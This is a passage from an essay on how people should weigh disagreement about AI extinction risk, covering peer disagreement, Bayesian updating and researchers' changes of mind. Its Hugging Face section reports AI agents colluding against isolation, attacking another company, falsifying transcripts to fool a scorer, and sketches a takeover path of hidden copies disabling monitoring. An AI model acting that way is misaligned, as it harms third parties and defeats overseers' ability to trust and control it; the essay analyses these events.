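Another objection is known as Pascal's mugging. If we must always act on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, anyone can demand anything by describing a bad enough disaster. Price accepts this, but answers that society has to rely on experts to identify the serious warnings, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". The second point is circular here, because the critics' complaint is that those probabilities have no basis. The first is better, though it depends on agreement about who the experts are. Agreement was easy with *Challenger*, because the engineers who predicted the rocket's failure had designed it.

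Another limit is that precaution can require large sacrifices. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would expect it to save 8 billion × 0.001 × 0.1 = 800,000 lives, and someone who puts it at 10% would expect 80 million. If the policy requires little sacrifice, as independent tests of new models would, both should support it despite their hundredfold disagreement. Now suppose the policy is a long pause that would lead to two million deaths by delaying new medicines. The pause is worth it only if the risk is above 0.25%, so the two would reach opposite conclusions.

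Delaying *Challenger* by a few days would have had very minor drawbacks. Deciding on AI measures with similarly minor drawbacks doesn't require knowing whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. But the missing data matter a great deal when deciding on a long pause or a ban, and Price's rule can't supply them.

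## What does it take to be open to persuasion on this question?

Nobody has data that would settle how large the risk is, so for now people can come closer to agreement only by responding to each other's arguments and to what AI does next. Andrew Ng promised in 2023 to keep an open mind, spoke to people who disagreed with him and remained unconvinced. That alone doesn't make him closed-minded, and a researcher who has heard his arguments and still expects doom isn't necessarily a fanatic.

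### An open mind and a firm view

People are open to persuasion if they tend to seek out opposing arguments and change their credence (the probability they give a claim) when the evidence warrants it. It's not obvious how anyone can be this open about something they firmly believe, since taking the opposite view seriously seems to require doubting their own.

Riggs (2010) argues that open-mindedness is mainly an attitude toward oneself as a believer, not toward any particular belief. Open-minded people know they could be wrong about anything they believe. A surgeon can be sure she has removed every swab from a patient and still want a nurse to count them, because she knows surgeons who felt just as sure have left swabs behind.

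Many people admit this and carry on as before. Kwong (2015), in *Open-Mindedness as Engagement*, explains that Riggs therefore adds two habits. Open-minded people learn where their thinking tends to go wrong, and they watch for signs that it is happening. A skeptic might notice that he ignores new alarms about technology because he has heard so many false ones. A safety researcher might notice that nearly all her friends share her fears.

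The philosopher Jason Baehr defines open-mindedness more broadly, as being willing and, within limits, able to step outside a "default cognitive standpoint" to take the merits of another seriously. Kwong repeats Baehr's example of students meeting Einstein's general theory of relativity, who have to relax their common-sense assumptions before they can understand it. Similarly, some people who say they reject the idea of superintelligence may never have managed to imagine it.

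Being open to persuasion doesn't require anyone to end up agreeing. Hare, in *Assessing One's Own Open-Mindedness*, insists that an open-minded person is not receptive to every idea and should be ready to reject palpable nonsense. Ng could therefore consider fairly the arguments that AI could cause extinction and still put the risk close to zero. It is harder to say what he should do if someone equally well-informed has heard all the same arguments and still disagrees with him.

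### Splitting the difference

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts with a restaurant bill that he and his friends split evenly. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. The two of them have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired tonight. Christensen thinks he should now give the two answers about equal probability.

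This is called the equal weight view. Adam Elga, who also defends it, argues for it with an example about horse races. Suppose that you and a friend are equally good at judging close finishes, and that whenever you disagree, you give yourself a 70% chance of being right. After many disagreements, you would become very confident that you were the better judge, even though nobody had told you which horses won. Elga considers this absurd, so he concludes that you should give yourself a 50% chance each time.

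Christensen also considers the idea that two people can read the same evidence differently and both be reasonable. He imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient. One thinks the first of two possible diagnoses is 65% likely, and the other thinks it is 35% likely. If the first diagnosis is right, the patient needs an excruciatingly painful treatment. If the first doctor grants that her colleague's opinion is just as well supported, she can hardly order that treatment just because the 65% estimate is her own. People who want to stop AI development, or to speed it up, are in a similar position, since everyone else has to live with the result.

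Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, takes the opposite side. He argues that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, the mere fact that an equally well-placed person strongly disagrees need not make it unreasonable to keep your view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) sets out his reasoning:

1. At first, you have the evidence and your own opinion of what it supports.
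2. You learn that someone just as competent has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.
3. The two opinions cancel out, which leaves the evidence.
4. So you should believe whatever the evidence supports, as you should have done before.

If you read the evidence correctly the first time, you can keep your view, and the person who disagrees with you should change theirs. But both of you will think you read it correctly.

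Kelly later gave up part of this argument. He now accepts that other people's opinions should carry some weight, but he still objects to simply splitting the difference. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, and two people misread it as 70% and 90%. If they meet at 80%, they agree but are still far from 30%. Skeptics and worried researchers could likewise converge on a wrong number.

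Kelly's objection is most convincing where the evidence is clear. In another of his examples, a Holocaust denier's opinion gives nobody a reason to doubt the overwhelming evidence that the Holocaust happened. The evidence on extinction from AI is thin and hard to interpret, so people should trust their own reading of it less and give more weight to the opinions of other informed people.

Even Christensen finds it difficult to live up to his own theory, which many good philosophers reject. He told the interview site 3:16 AM that he suspects he is "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". (Conciliationism is the general name for views on which people should move toward those who disagree with them.)

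### Ng and Hinton as peers

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it. Kelly defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments and who are equals in qualities such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

Ng and Geoffrey Hinton are close to being peers on how neural networks learn. Ng has more experience of turning AI into products, while Hinton has made the danger a main subject of his public work since he left Google. Neither has special training in war, political institutions or how species die out, which matter for the later steps of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that peers don't have to match in every respect, because advantages can cancel out. It also suggests that people who can't tell which side is better placed should respond as they would to a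 disagreement between peers. On that advice, most outsiders should treat the two men roughly as peers.

Ng may see it differently, and Elga's version of the equal weight view would allow him to. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and what rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion, however clever and honest Beth is.

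Extinction risk also raises related questions, such as how soon AI could surpass people and whether understanding human wishes makes a system safer. A reader's comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that machine-learning researchers may be divided mainly over how far abstract arguments can establish strong conclusions without direct data. Ng could admire Hinton as a scientist and still think Hinton trusts such arguments far too much.

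That position is coherent but risky, because it lets people discount those who disagree with them most. Elga accepts that, in practice, his view means deferring most to people with a similar outlook. He adds that it still demands much more deference than most people show.

Ng's estimate should rise a lot even if he gives Hinton's very little weight. Suppose Ng gave a 1% chance to Hinton's 10% being the right number and a 99% chance to his own one in 10 million. His new estimate would be about 0.1%, which is ten thousand times his old one. If Hinton gave Ng's number a 1% chance, he would only go from 10% to 9.9%. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because Hinton's covers a somewhat broader outcome.

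### How outsiders can choose between experts

Most people can't assess the technical arguments themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Credentials and interests don't help in deciding which side to believe, because both sides have plenty of credentials and people on both sides have money or reputations at stake. Track records are of little use so far, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

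Arguments are more promising, even for someone who can't check the premises. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other never offers a rebuttal, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns against relying on how quick and smooth the answers are, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

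Counting the experts who hold a view is less reliable than it looks, because some may have adopted it from others. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand such followers would not make his view more credible. Some agreement about AI is probably of this kind. A young safety researcher who is worried because Hinton is worried adds little evidence beyond Hinton's opinion, and the same is true of an engineer who dismisses the danger because Ng does.

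Goldman also distinguishes strong experts, who know many of the true answers to the main questions in their field, from weak experts, who know the existing evidence and what other researchers have made of it. Nobody can yet identify strong experts on whether AI will kill everyone, because that question has no known answer. Weak expertise is easier to check, and Severin Field's 2025 survey suggests that many AI researchers lack it on this subject.

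In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks whether a novice's situation is hopeless if all the experts may be biased, and thinks that novices are often in that position. *No Trespassing!* (2024) doubts that novices can reliably work out which expert to believe. That doubt seems justified if the novice has to choose one expert. But she can instead keep a wide range of estimates in mind and look at how people on each side behave when challenged.

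### Five signs that others can check

Hare offers ten questions for people to ask themselves, including whether they have made a genuine effort to find merit in an opposing view before attacking it. He cites Bertrand Russell's observation that we see ourselves as resolute and other people as pigheaded, so it is safer to rely on things that others can observe. A person who is open to persuasion on extinction risk:

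1. says in advance what evidence would change their mind, and roughly by how much;
2. seeks out the best opponents;
3. can state the opposing case so that the people who hold it accept the summary;
4. reports what came of the exchange, including any points they conceded;
5. moves when the evidence they named arrives.

Naming the evidence in advance is the most important of these, because people can fit almost any event to their existing view afterward. It also gives opponents something to look for.

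Summarizing the other side well is a sign of careful listening, but it doesn't guarantee a change of mind. In the 2023 debate between skeptics and worried researchers, each group could describe the other's arguments accurately, and their estimates hardly moved. Changing an estimate isn't a perfect sign of openness either, since someone who does so after every conversation may just be easily led. A person whose estimate barely changes may have responded well to weak evidence. How far someone should move also depends on where they started.

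### How far the same evidence moves different people

Suppose a new finding is 20 times more likely if AI will kill everyone than if it won't. For example, people might expect the finding with 40% probability in the first case and 2% in the second. Such a finding would be strong evidence that AI will kill everyone.

Someone who starts at 10% should update like this:

1. Turn the probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the claim is false: 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111.
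2. Multiply the odds by the strength of the evidence: 0.111 × 20 = 2.22.
3. Turn the result back into a probability: 2.22 ÷ 3.22 = 69%.

For evidence that is 20 times likelier if the risk is *not* real, divide by 20 at the second step.

| Starting credence | Evidence | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 times likelier if the risk is real | about 69% |
| One in 10 million | 20 times likelier if the risk is real | about two in a million |
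| 95% | 20 times likelier if the risk is not real | about 49% |
| 99.9% | 20 times likelier if the risk is not real | about 98% |

All four people multiplied or divided their odds by 20, so they all responded equally well, but only two would seem to have changed their minds. Someone who starts at one in 10 million could listen carefully, weigh the evidence correctly and end up at two in a million, and everyone else would think he hadn't listened.

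He would need five independent findings of this strength to raise his estimate above 10%. Someone who starts at 99.9% would need three to fall below 50%. If the decisive evidence comes late, there may not be time for either of them to see that many.

An extreme credence is sometimes right. Anyone who knows that a lottery has a million tickets and one winner should put the chance that a particular ticket wins at one in a million. Such a credence can still change quickly. Suppose your friend says that her ticket won, and people with losing tickets say this by mistake or as a joke only one time in 10,000. The probability that she won should rise from one in a million to about 1%, and much further if she then shows you a letter from the lottery company.

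An extreme probability is justified for a lottery because somebody can count the tickets. A long record of similar cases or a well-tested scientific theory could also justify one. We have none of these for extinction by AI, so an estimate near 0% or 100% has to rest on an argument, which may contain a mistake. That possibility undermines Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom as well as Ng's figure. If there is a 1% chance that Yampolskiy's reasoning is wrong, and doom would have a 50% chance in that case, his estimate shouldn't be higher than 99.5%.

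People with extreme estimates therefore have to be open to revising their starting number as well as to new evidence. Ng could go from one in 10 million to one in 1,000 without any laboratory discovery if he decided that he had trusted his own calculation too much.

### Expecting to be more worried later

Openness also applies to evidence that people already expect. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes people who become much more frightened each time a company releases a better model. If the improvement surprised them, their reaction may be reasonable. But many of them expected better models, so they should already have been more worried.

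Carlsmith's rule is that your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. He gives the example of someone in 2023 who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

There is an 80% chance that her estimate will rise by eight points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32. She will probably become more worried, but the average change is zero. If she says 10% today while expecting to say 50% once she has seen the model, today's estimate leaves out something she already knows.

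The rule also limits the probability a skeptic can give to a large rise in their own credence. If there is a chance *q* that their credence will become *x* times as high, that possibility alone contributes *q* × *x* times their present credence to the average. The average can't be higher than their present credence, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. A skeptic should never think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

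This limit is very strict for anyone with a tiny estimate. One in 10 million is 100,000 times smaller than 1%, so Ng would have to think there was at most a one in 100,000 chance that any future evidence would raise his estimate to 1%. That evidence could include an AI system copying itself across the internet against its developers' wishes, or Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun both announcing that they now expect extinction. If he thinks there is even a 1% chance of an event that would raise his estimate to 1%, his estimate today should be at least one in 10,000.

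As Carlsmith points out, the same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who is 99.99% sure should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99% or lower. It would take great confidence to expect so little change of mind about a technology whose designs change every year.

Carlsmith applied the rule to himself. In an earlier report, he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these implied that once such systems existed, he would see only about an 8% chance of catastrophe. He realized he would be far more scared than that when actually facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, so he decided 5% had been too low.

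Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because things that haven't happened yet feel unreal. He quotes Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who compares calling the risk from AI abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. But future fear isn't always a good guide. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane. He shouldn't raise his estimate now, because his fear won't be evidence about the aircraft. Ng might say the same about becoming frightened among frightened colleagues, but to be consistent he would also have to distrust any calm he felt among skeptics.

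### Ng and a researcher certain of doom

Ng does best at seeking out opponents. In *Existential Risk?* he asked readers to suggest people he should speak to, and he then talked to Hinton and Bengio, two of the strongest opponents he could have found. To meet the same standard, a researcher who is 99.9% sure of doom would have to talk to people like Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than collect foolish remarks from strangers on social media.

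He does worse at saying what would change his mind, since the letter doesn't name any finding that would. He came closer when he broke the risk into steps for the US Senate, because the steps make it possible to see which estimates a new discovery would affect, but he didn't say which discovery would be enough. The researcher would need to be at least as specific. She could say, for example, that her estimate would fall below 50% if several generations of increasingly capable AI accepted correction even when they had a real opportunity to avoid it. If only humanity's survival would persuade her, she is asking for evidence that will come too late to be useful, and so is a skeptic who demands proof that AI can kill everyone.

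Few alignment researchers would accept Ng's summary of their case, that "it could happen". An alignment researcher would fail just as clearly to summarize the skeptics' case if she said that they haven't read the arguments or are protecting their investments. She would have to explain why Ng thinks engineers will fix problems faster than the problems become dangerous, and explain it well enough for him to accept her account.

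Ng reported back less than five months after he promised to, but he left out the names and arguments that would have let readers judge his fairness. The researcher would owe her readers those details, including anything a skeptic said that she couldn't answer.

It's hard to say whether Ng changed his view when the evidence changed, because he had never said what evidence would persuade him. But his reactions seem uneven. He was reassured when GPT-4 didn't start a nuclear war in his test, but he treated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as just an engineering problem. If good behavior by an AI system lowers someone's estimate of the risk, bad behavior has to raise it, or the estimate could only go down. The increase could be small, since people stopped the agents, but Ng didn't mention any increase.

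A researcher certain of doom can make this mistake in reverse. When an AI system attacks a company, she says it has shown its true nature, and when a system behaves well, she says it is hiding its true nature. Suppose she thinks a dangerous system would pass a given safety test 90% of the time, because it would be pretending to be safe, and a safe system would pass 95% of the time. A dangerous system is then twice as likely to fail (10% versus 5%), so a failure should double her odds that the system is dangerous. A pass should lower her original odds by about 5%. She can reasonably give a failure much more weight than a pass, but she shouldn't ignore the pass.

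Ng's record is therefore mixed. He made a real effort to hear the other side but then described its views poorly. These tests also don't show who is right about extinction risk, because open-minded and closed-minded people alike can be right or wrong.

### The case against asking for openness

Some people think nobody should ask for openness on this question. A respectful hearing can make a weak claim look stronger than it is, particularly when it comes from a famous scientist in public. Hare says a person can be open-minded without paying respectful attention to Holocaust deniers. Critics who regard talk of extinction as a fantasy that helps AI companies may feel similarly about debating it.

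Open-mindedness also carries a risk for the listener. Kwong describes a problem, raised by Riggs, for a person who already thinks very carefully. If she spends her time with less careful thinkers, she will probably waste much of it and may exchange a truth for a falsehood. *Open-mindedness*, a paper on education, also urges caution about teaching students to imitate philosophers' models of the virtue, which may have drawbacks.

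These are good reasons to be selective about which claims to take seriously, but less persuasive reasons to ignore extinction risk altogether. Many AI researchers consider the risk far from negligible, and they can already test some steps of the argument. Holocaust denial has nothing comparable in its favor. Still, people can give the general claim a fair hearing without taking every version of it equally seriously. Gary Marcus can reasonably spend little time on the idea that everyone will be dead by 2030 and more on what might happen over a century.

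Another objection is that someone can politely invite arguments instead of giving an answer. Saying "I'm keeping an open mind" is easy and sounds generous, but it leaves the other side to do all the explaining and lets the speaker put off a decision indefinitely. Ng's promise was better because he also said he would report his findings, so people could later check whether he kept it.

Worried researchers can also use appeals to openness to avoid a question. Ng asked how AI would kill everyone, and telling him to keep an open mind or sending him a long reading list doesn't answer that. People mostly ask for open-mindedness from those who disagree with them. The request is fairer when the person making it first says what would lower their own estimate of the risk, and by how much.

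## Who has changed their mind, and what moved them?

Several well-known researchers have publicly changed their minds about the danger from AI, most of them toward more worry. Two separate beliefs can lie behind such a change. One is about when AI will surpass people, and the other is about what happens after that. Roughly,

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(superhuman AI by that date) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

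Suppose a researcher thinks superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it arrives, a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. She then puts the risk of catastrophe over those 20 years at 3%. If she sees a new model and raises the chance of arrival to 60%, her estimate of the risk rises to 18%, although she has learned nothing about whether people could control such a system. A colleague who revises the chance of arrival in the same way, but thinks superhuman AI would have only a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, goes from 0.01% to 0.06% and would still be considered a doubter.

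### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Geoffrey Hinton's change in 2023 was mostly about timing. When he left Google that May, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer believed that. He explained to *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so he suspected that it had a better way of learning. He also pointed out that copies of a digital model can share what each has learned almost instantly, which people can't do.

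Hinton was pessimistic about controlling superhuman AI well before 2023. *The New Yorker* quoted him in 2015 as saying there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling" more intelligent ones, but at the time he didn't expect superhuman AI before 2070. What he saw in 2023 led him to expect the danger decades sooner.

Yoshua Bengio also changed his timeline. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that leading researchers, including him, had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away but now believed it "could be within a few years or decades". His attitude to the danger seems to have changed too. He had told the BBC in May, "You could say I feel lost," and in an August blog post he described how hard it is for AI researchers to accept that work they are proud of could end in catastrophe. If he is right, some researchers who know the arguments set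 them aside because believing them would be painful.

Bengio's more recent reasons include how AI systems behave. In 2025 remarks quoted in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he cited experiments in which a model forced to choose between its goals and a person's life might let the person die. He added that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. His view of what governments should do would therefore stay the same even if his estimate of the risk fell a lot.

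The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind more sharply. In 2022 he argued in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had no idea what it was saying. A year later he told a podcast interviewer that it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing", and that he expected AI to eclipse humanity soon. He had believed for decades that machines would need something like human understanding to do what the new models were doing. His fear is broader than extinction, because AI could eclipse people without killing them.

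All three men were reacting to much the same models, but other people saw those models and didn't change their minds. Yann LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and was later Bengio's colleague at Bell Labs. He still thinks engineers can build safe AI, despite the models' impressive abilities and his two old friends' alarm.

### Christiano's nearer deadline

Paul Christiano's warning of September 2026 seems to be a smaller change from his earlier estimates than the reversal Semafor presented. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. In 2026 he gave a 15% chance of irreversible loss of control within three years.

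If his view of the danger had stayed the same, 15% within three years would imply a chance of about 68% (0.15 ÷ 0.22) that sufficiently powerful AI arrives in that time. In October 2023 he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was only a 15% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere by 2030. A Dyson sphere is a vast structure that captures most of a star's energy, and he was using it as shorthand for extremely powerful AI. A much shorter timeline could therefore explain the entire change.

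Christiano gives reasons of both kinds, though. One is the prospect that AI companies will soon automate their own research, which concerns timing. He also wrote that recent incidents suggest power-seeking by AI agents is more than a theoretical possibility, which concerns danger. A sudden acceleration affects both, because it would leave less time to fix whatever goes wrong.

Commenters on the statement disagreed about how optimistic Christiano used to be. One remembered him and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the field's two main thinkers before 2023, with Yudkowsky as the pessimist and Christiano arguing that alignment was relatively easy. But in a 2016 essay that also came up in the discussion, Christiano said he was "extremely unhappy" with "a significant risk of trouble". He was more pessimistic than almost anyone else, though less so than Yudkowsky, who has long expected AI to kill everyone.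 Christiano's new position on OpenAI's nonprofit board probably didn't make him exaggerate, since he says he owns no shares in the company and some commenters thought a director would have to soften his language.

### People who became less worried

Bengio has also moved in the other direction. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because he had become much more confident in the technical approach of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. LawZero is trying to build "non-agentic" AI, which would help keep other systems safe without pursuing goals of its own. He still co-wrote the September 2026 paper about an intelligence explosion. The two positions are consistent, since a safe design is useful only if companies adopt it before they build something dangerous.

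Others have become less worried because of how people responded to the danger. Three of the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave that reason for lowering their estimates.

Argument alone can also change an expert's mind, though it made Joe Carlsmith more worried. He raised his 5% estimate because of his reasoning about predictable changes of mind, not because of a new model or incident.

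### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. As Gates, in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, explains, each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and centered on two arguments:

1. Highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous.
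2. Such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited, and this is dangerous.

Gates illustrated both with the example of an AI chief executive. Someone tells it to maximize profit without exploiting anybody, but nobody knows how to write "without exploiting anybody" as mathematics. The AI then notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. If people approve its plans based on a one-page memo, it can leave out the awkward facts.

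At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the first argument valid, and 55 said the same of the second. These figures overstate how firmly they agreed. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 58 called it *invalid* at some point, so at least 18 said both. The usual objections to the second argument were that designers would choose a better objective, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. Gates also found that researchers rarely worried about human-level AI unless they expected it to ever arrive.

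Five or six months later, Gates asked 86 of the researchers whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said yes, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The best predictor of a yes was whether they had told Gates during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Their earlier views on timing and their opinion of the arguments did not predict their answer.

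That is a striking result for an hour of conversation, but in the follow-up the interviewer didn't ask which way the researchers' beliefs had moved, or how far. A researcher who became more convinced that the arguments were wrong could also have answered yes. Some may have said yes to be kind, since they were replying to the person who had interviewed them.

The interviews nevertheless suggest that many researchers could still change their minds, because they were hearing the case for the first time. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and Severin Field found a similar gap in knowledge in his 2025 survey. Nine of the 30 researchers who said human-level AI would never come also gave a date for it in the same interview.

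### A debate in Toronto and a talk at Harvard

Organizers can measure whether an event changes opinions by having the audience vote before and after it. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, put the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to an audience in Toronto. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, once Hofstadter's doctoral student, argued against it.

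Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterward it was 64% to 36%, so LeCun and Mitchell won with a net shift of three percentage points. Many more people may have changed their minds, since the result would be the same if 13% had switched to opposing the motion and 10% to supporting it. The motion also didn't include a probability, so someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 40% to 5% during the debate could have voted yes both times.

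Nearly three years later, an audience's views shifted the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a Harvard science book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

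About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match answers from before and after for 89 of them. Participants estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of 89) gave the same answer twice. How the other 35 changed their answers depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject.

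| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could engage better with counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But "20%" of the experts is two people, who had rated their own expertise.

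These participants provide little evidence about AI researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any field, and nearly all had chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts human extinction. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them dropped out because Soares hadn't impressed them, the results exaggerate his effect. Soares was also one of the study's two authors, although the paper openly reports the awkward result for experts.

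The format may explain the difference between Toronto and Harvard. Two strong opponents answered Bengio and Tegmark, while Soares faced a moderator whose job was partly to draw him out. In both places listeners moved toward the side that performed better. That is a good reason to distrust a change of mind, in either direction, that comes from hearing one capable advocate. A better test would be to bring the listeners back a few months later, as Gates did, after they had heard the other side.

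### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 worried and doubtful researchers had a real event to interpret. The most detailed independent account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for another research group, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and pieced together the following:

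1. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.
2. The agents were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for each other in the system they used to install software, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
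3. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking in. But they believed, wrongly, that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way.
4. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.
5. Some tampered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while it really ran another. The cases that the investigators found were small tests.

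Some agents risked failing their own task so the others could learn something. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as out of bounds and unethical but joined because it would help the group. In the cases the investigators saw where agents discussed altering transcripts, they aimed to deceive the scorer and never mentioned deceiving people.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

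### Two readings of the same attack

Cotra was already worried about AI before she joined the investigation, but the attack still surprised her. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had got wrong, including the number of agents and their motive, which she had assumed was to steal the answers. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

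Her "50%" refers to the distance toward takeover along several scales, such as how many agents cooperate, how long they pursue a goal and how much they deceive, rather than the probability of takeover. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, disable the monitoring and gain control of the company's research. Nobody knows how to measure "50%" on such a path, and the later steps are much harder than the ones the agents took. Her claim about hidden copies is more useful, because people can check it by the spring of 2027.

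Doubters saw a badly run test. In *Did OpenAI's New Model “Go Rogue”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) pointed out that a language model only produces text and can't break into anything without a control program that gives it hacking tools and keeps prompting it. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, once a safety contractor at OpenAI, called the "rogue AI" coverage abysmal. Haldar, in the subtitle of *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would have preferred a dry report like those on air crashes.

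In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) objected to Dwarkesh Patel calling the agents a civilization. She thinks such language distracts from the failures of the humans at OpenAI. She wrote after the investigators had published, so her doubts didn't come from a lack of facts.

The facts support part of each reading. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but let them share an installation system that was never designed to keep users apart, and it gave them tasks nobody could complete. Better engineering would probably have prevented the attack. But poor isolation explains only how the agents *could* cooperate and attack another company, not why hundreds of them did so after writing that they shouldn't. Newport's point is correct but isn't very reassuring, because companies routinely give models the control programs and tools he describes.

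However, the agents were trying to get a passing score. They were persistent and willing to deceive, but showed no goal that would outlast the test. Someone who thinks extinction requires such a goal can accept every fact in the report and raise their estimate of the risk only slightly.

The investigation did not cover the evidence that would best distinguish the two readings. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. Some evidence of a pattern has appeared since. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* mentions later reports of agents attacking a German wiki, a gym's booking site and an Australian government health site, without causing significant damage.

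Many people read the attack as support for a view they already held. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 23 July that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, citing the attack as an example of why this was needed. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* drew a lesson about open models, because closed models had failed to help Hugging Face defend itself and the company had turned to an open-weight one.

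Some people on social media used arguments that no behavior by an AI system could refute. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes users who said that the attack was marketing, or that there was nothing to worry about because software can't have intentions, an argument that would apply equally well to an AI system that had killed a million people.

### Arguments, capabilities and colleagues

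In the best-known cases, new AI capabilities usually prompted the change. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all spoke up within months of GPT-4's release, and Christiano did so when he thought AI might soon automate AI research. None of them says a new argument for extinction risk persuaded him.

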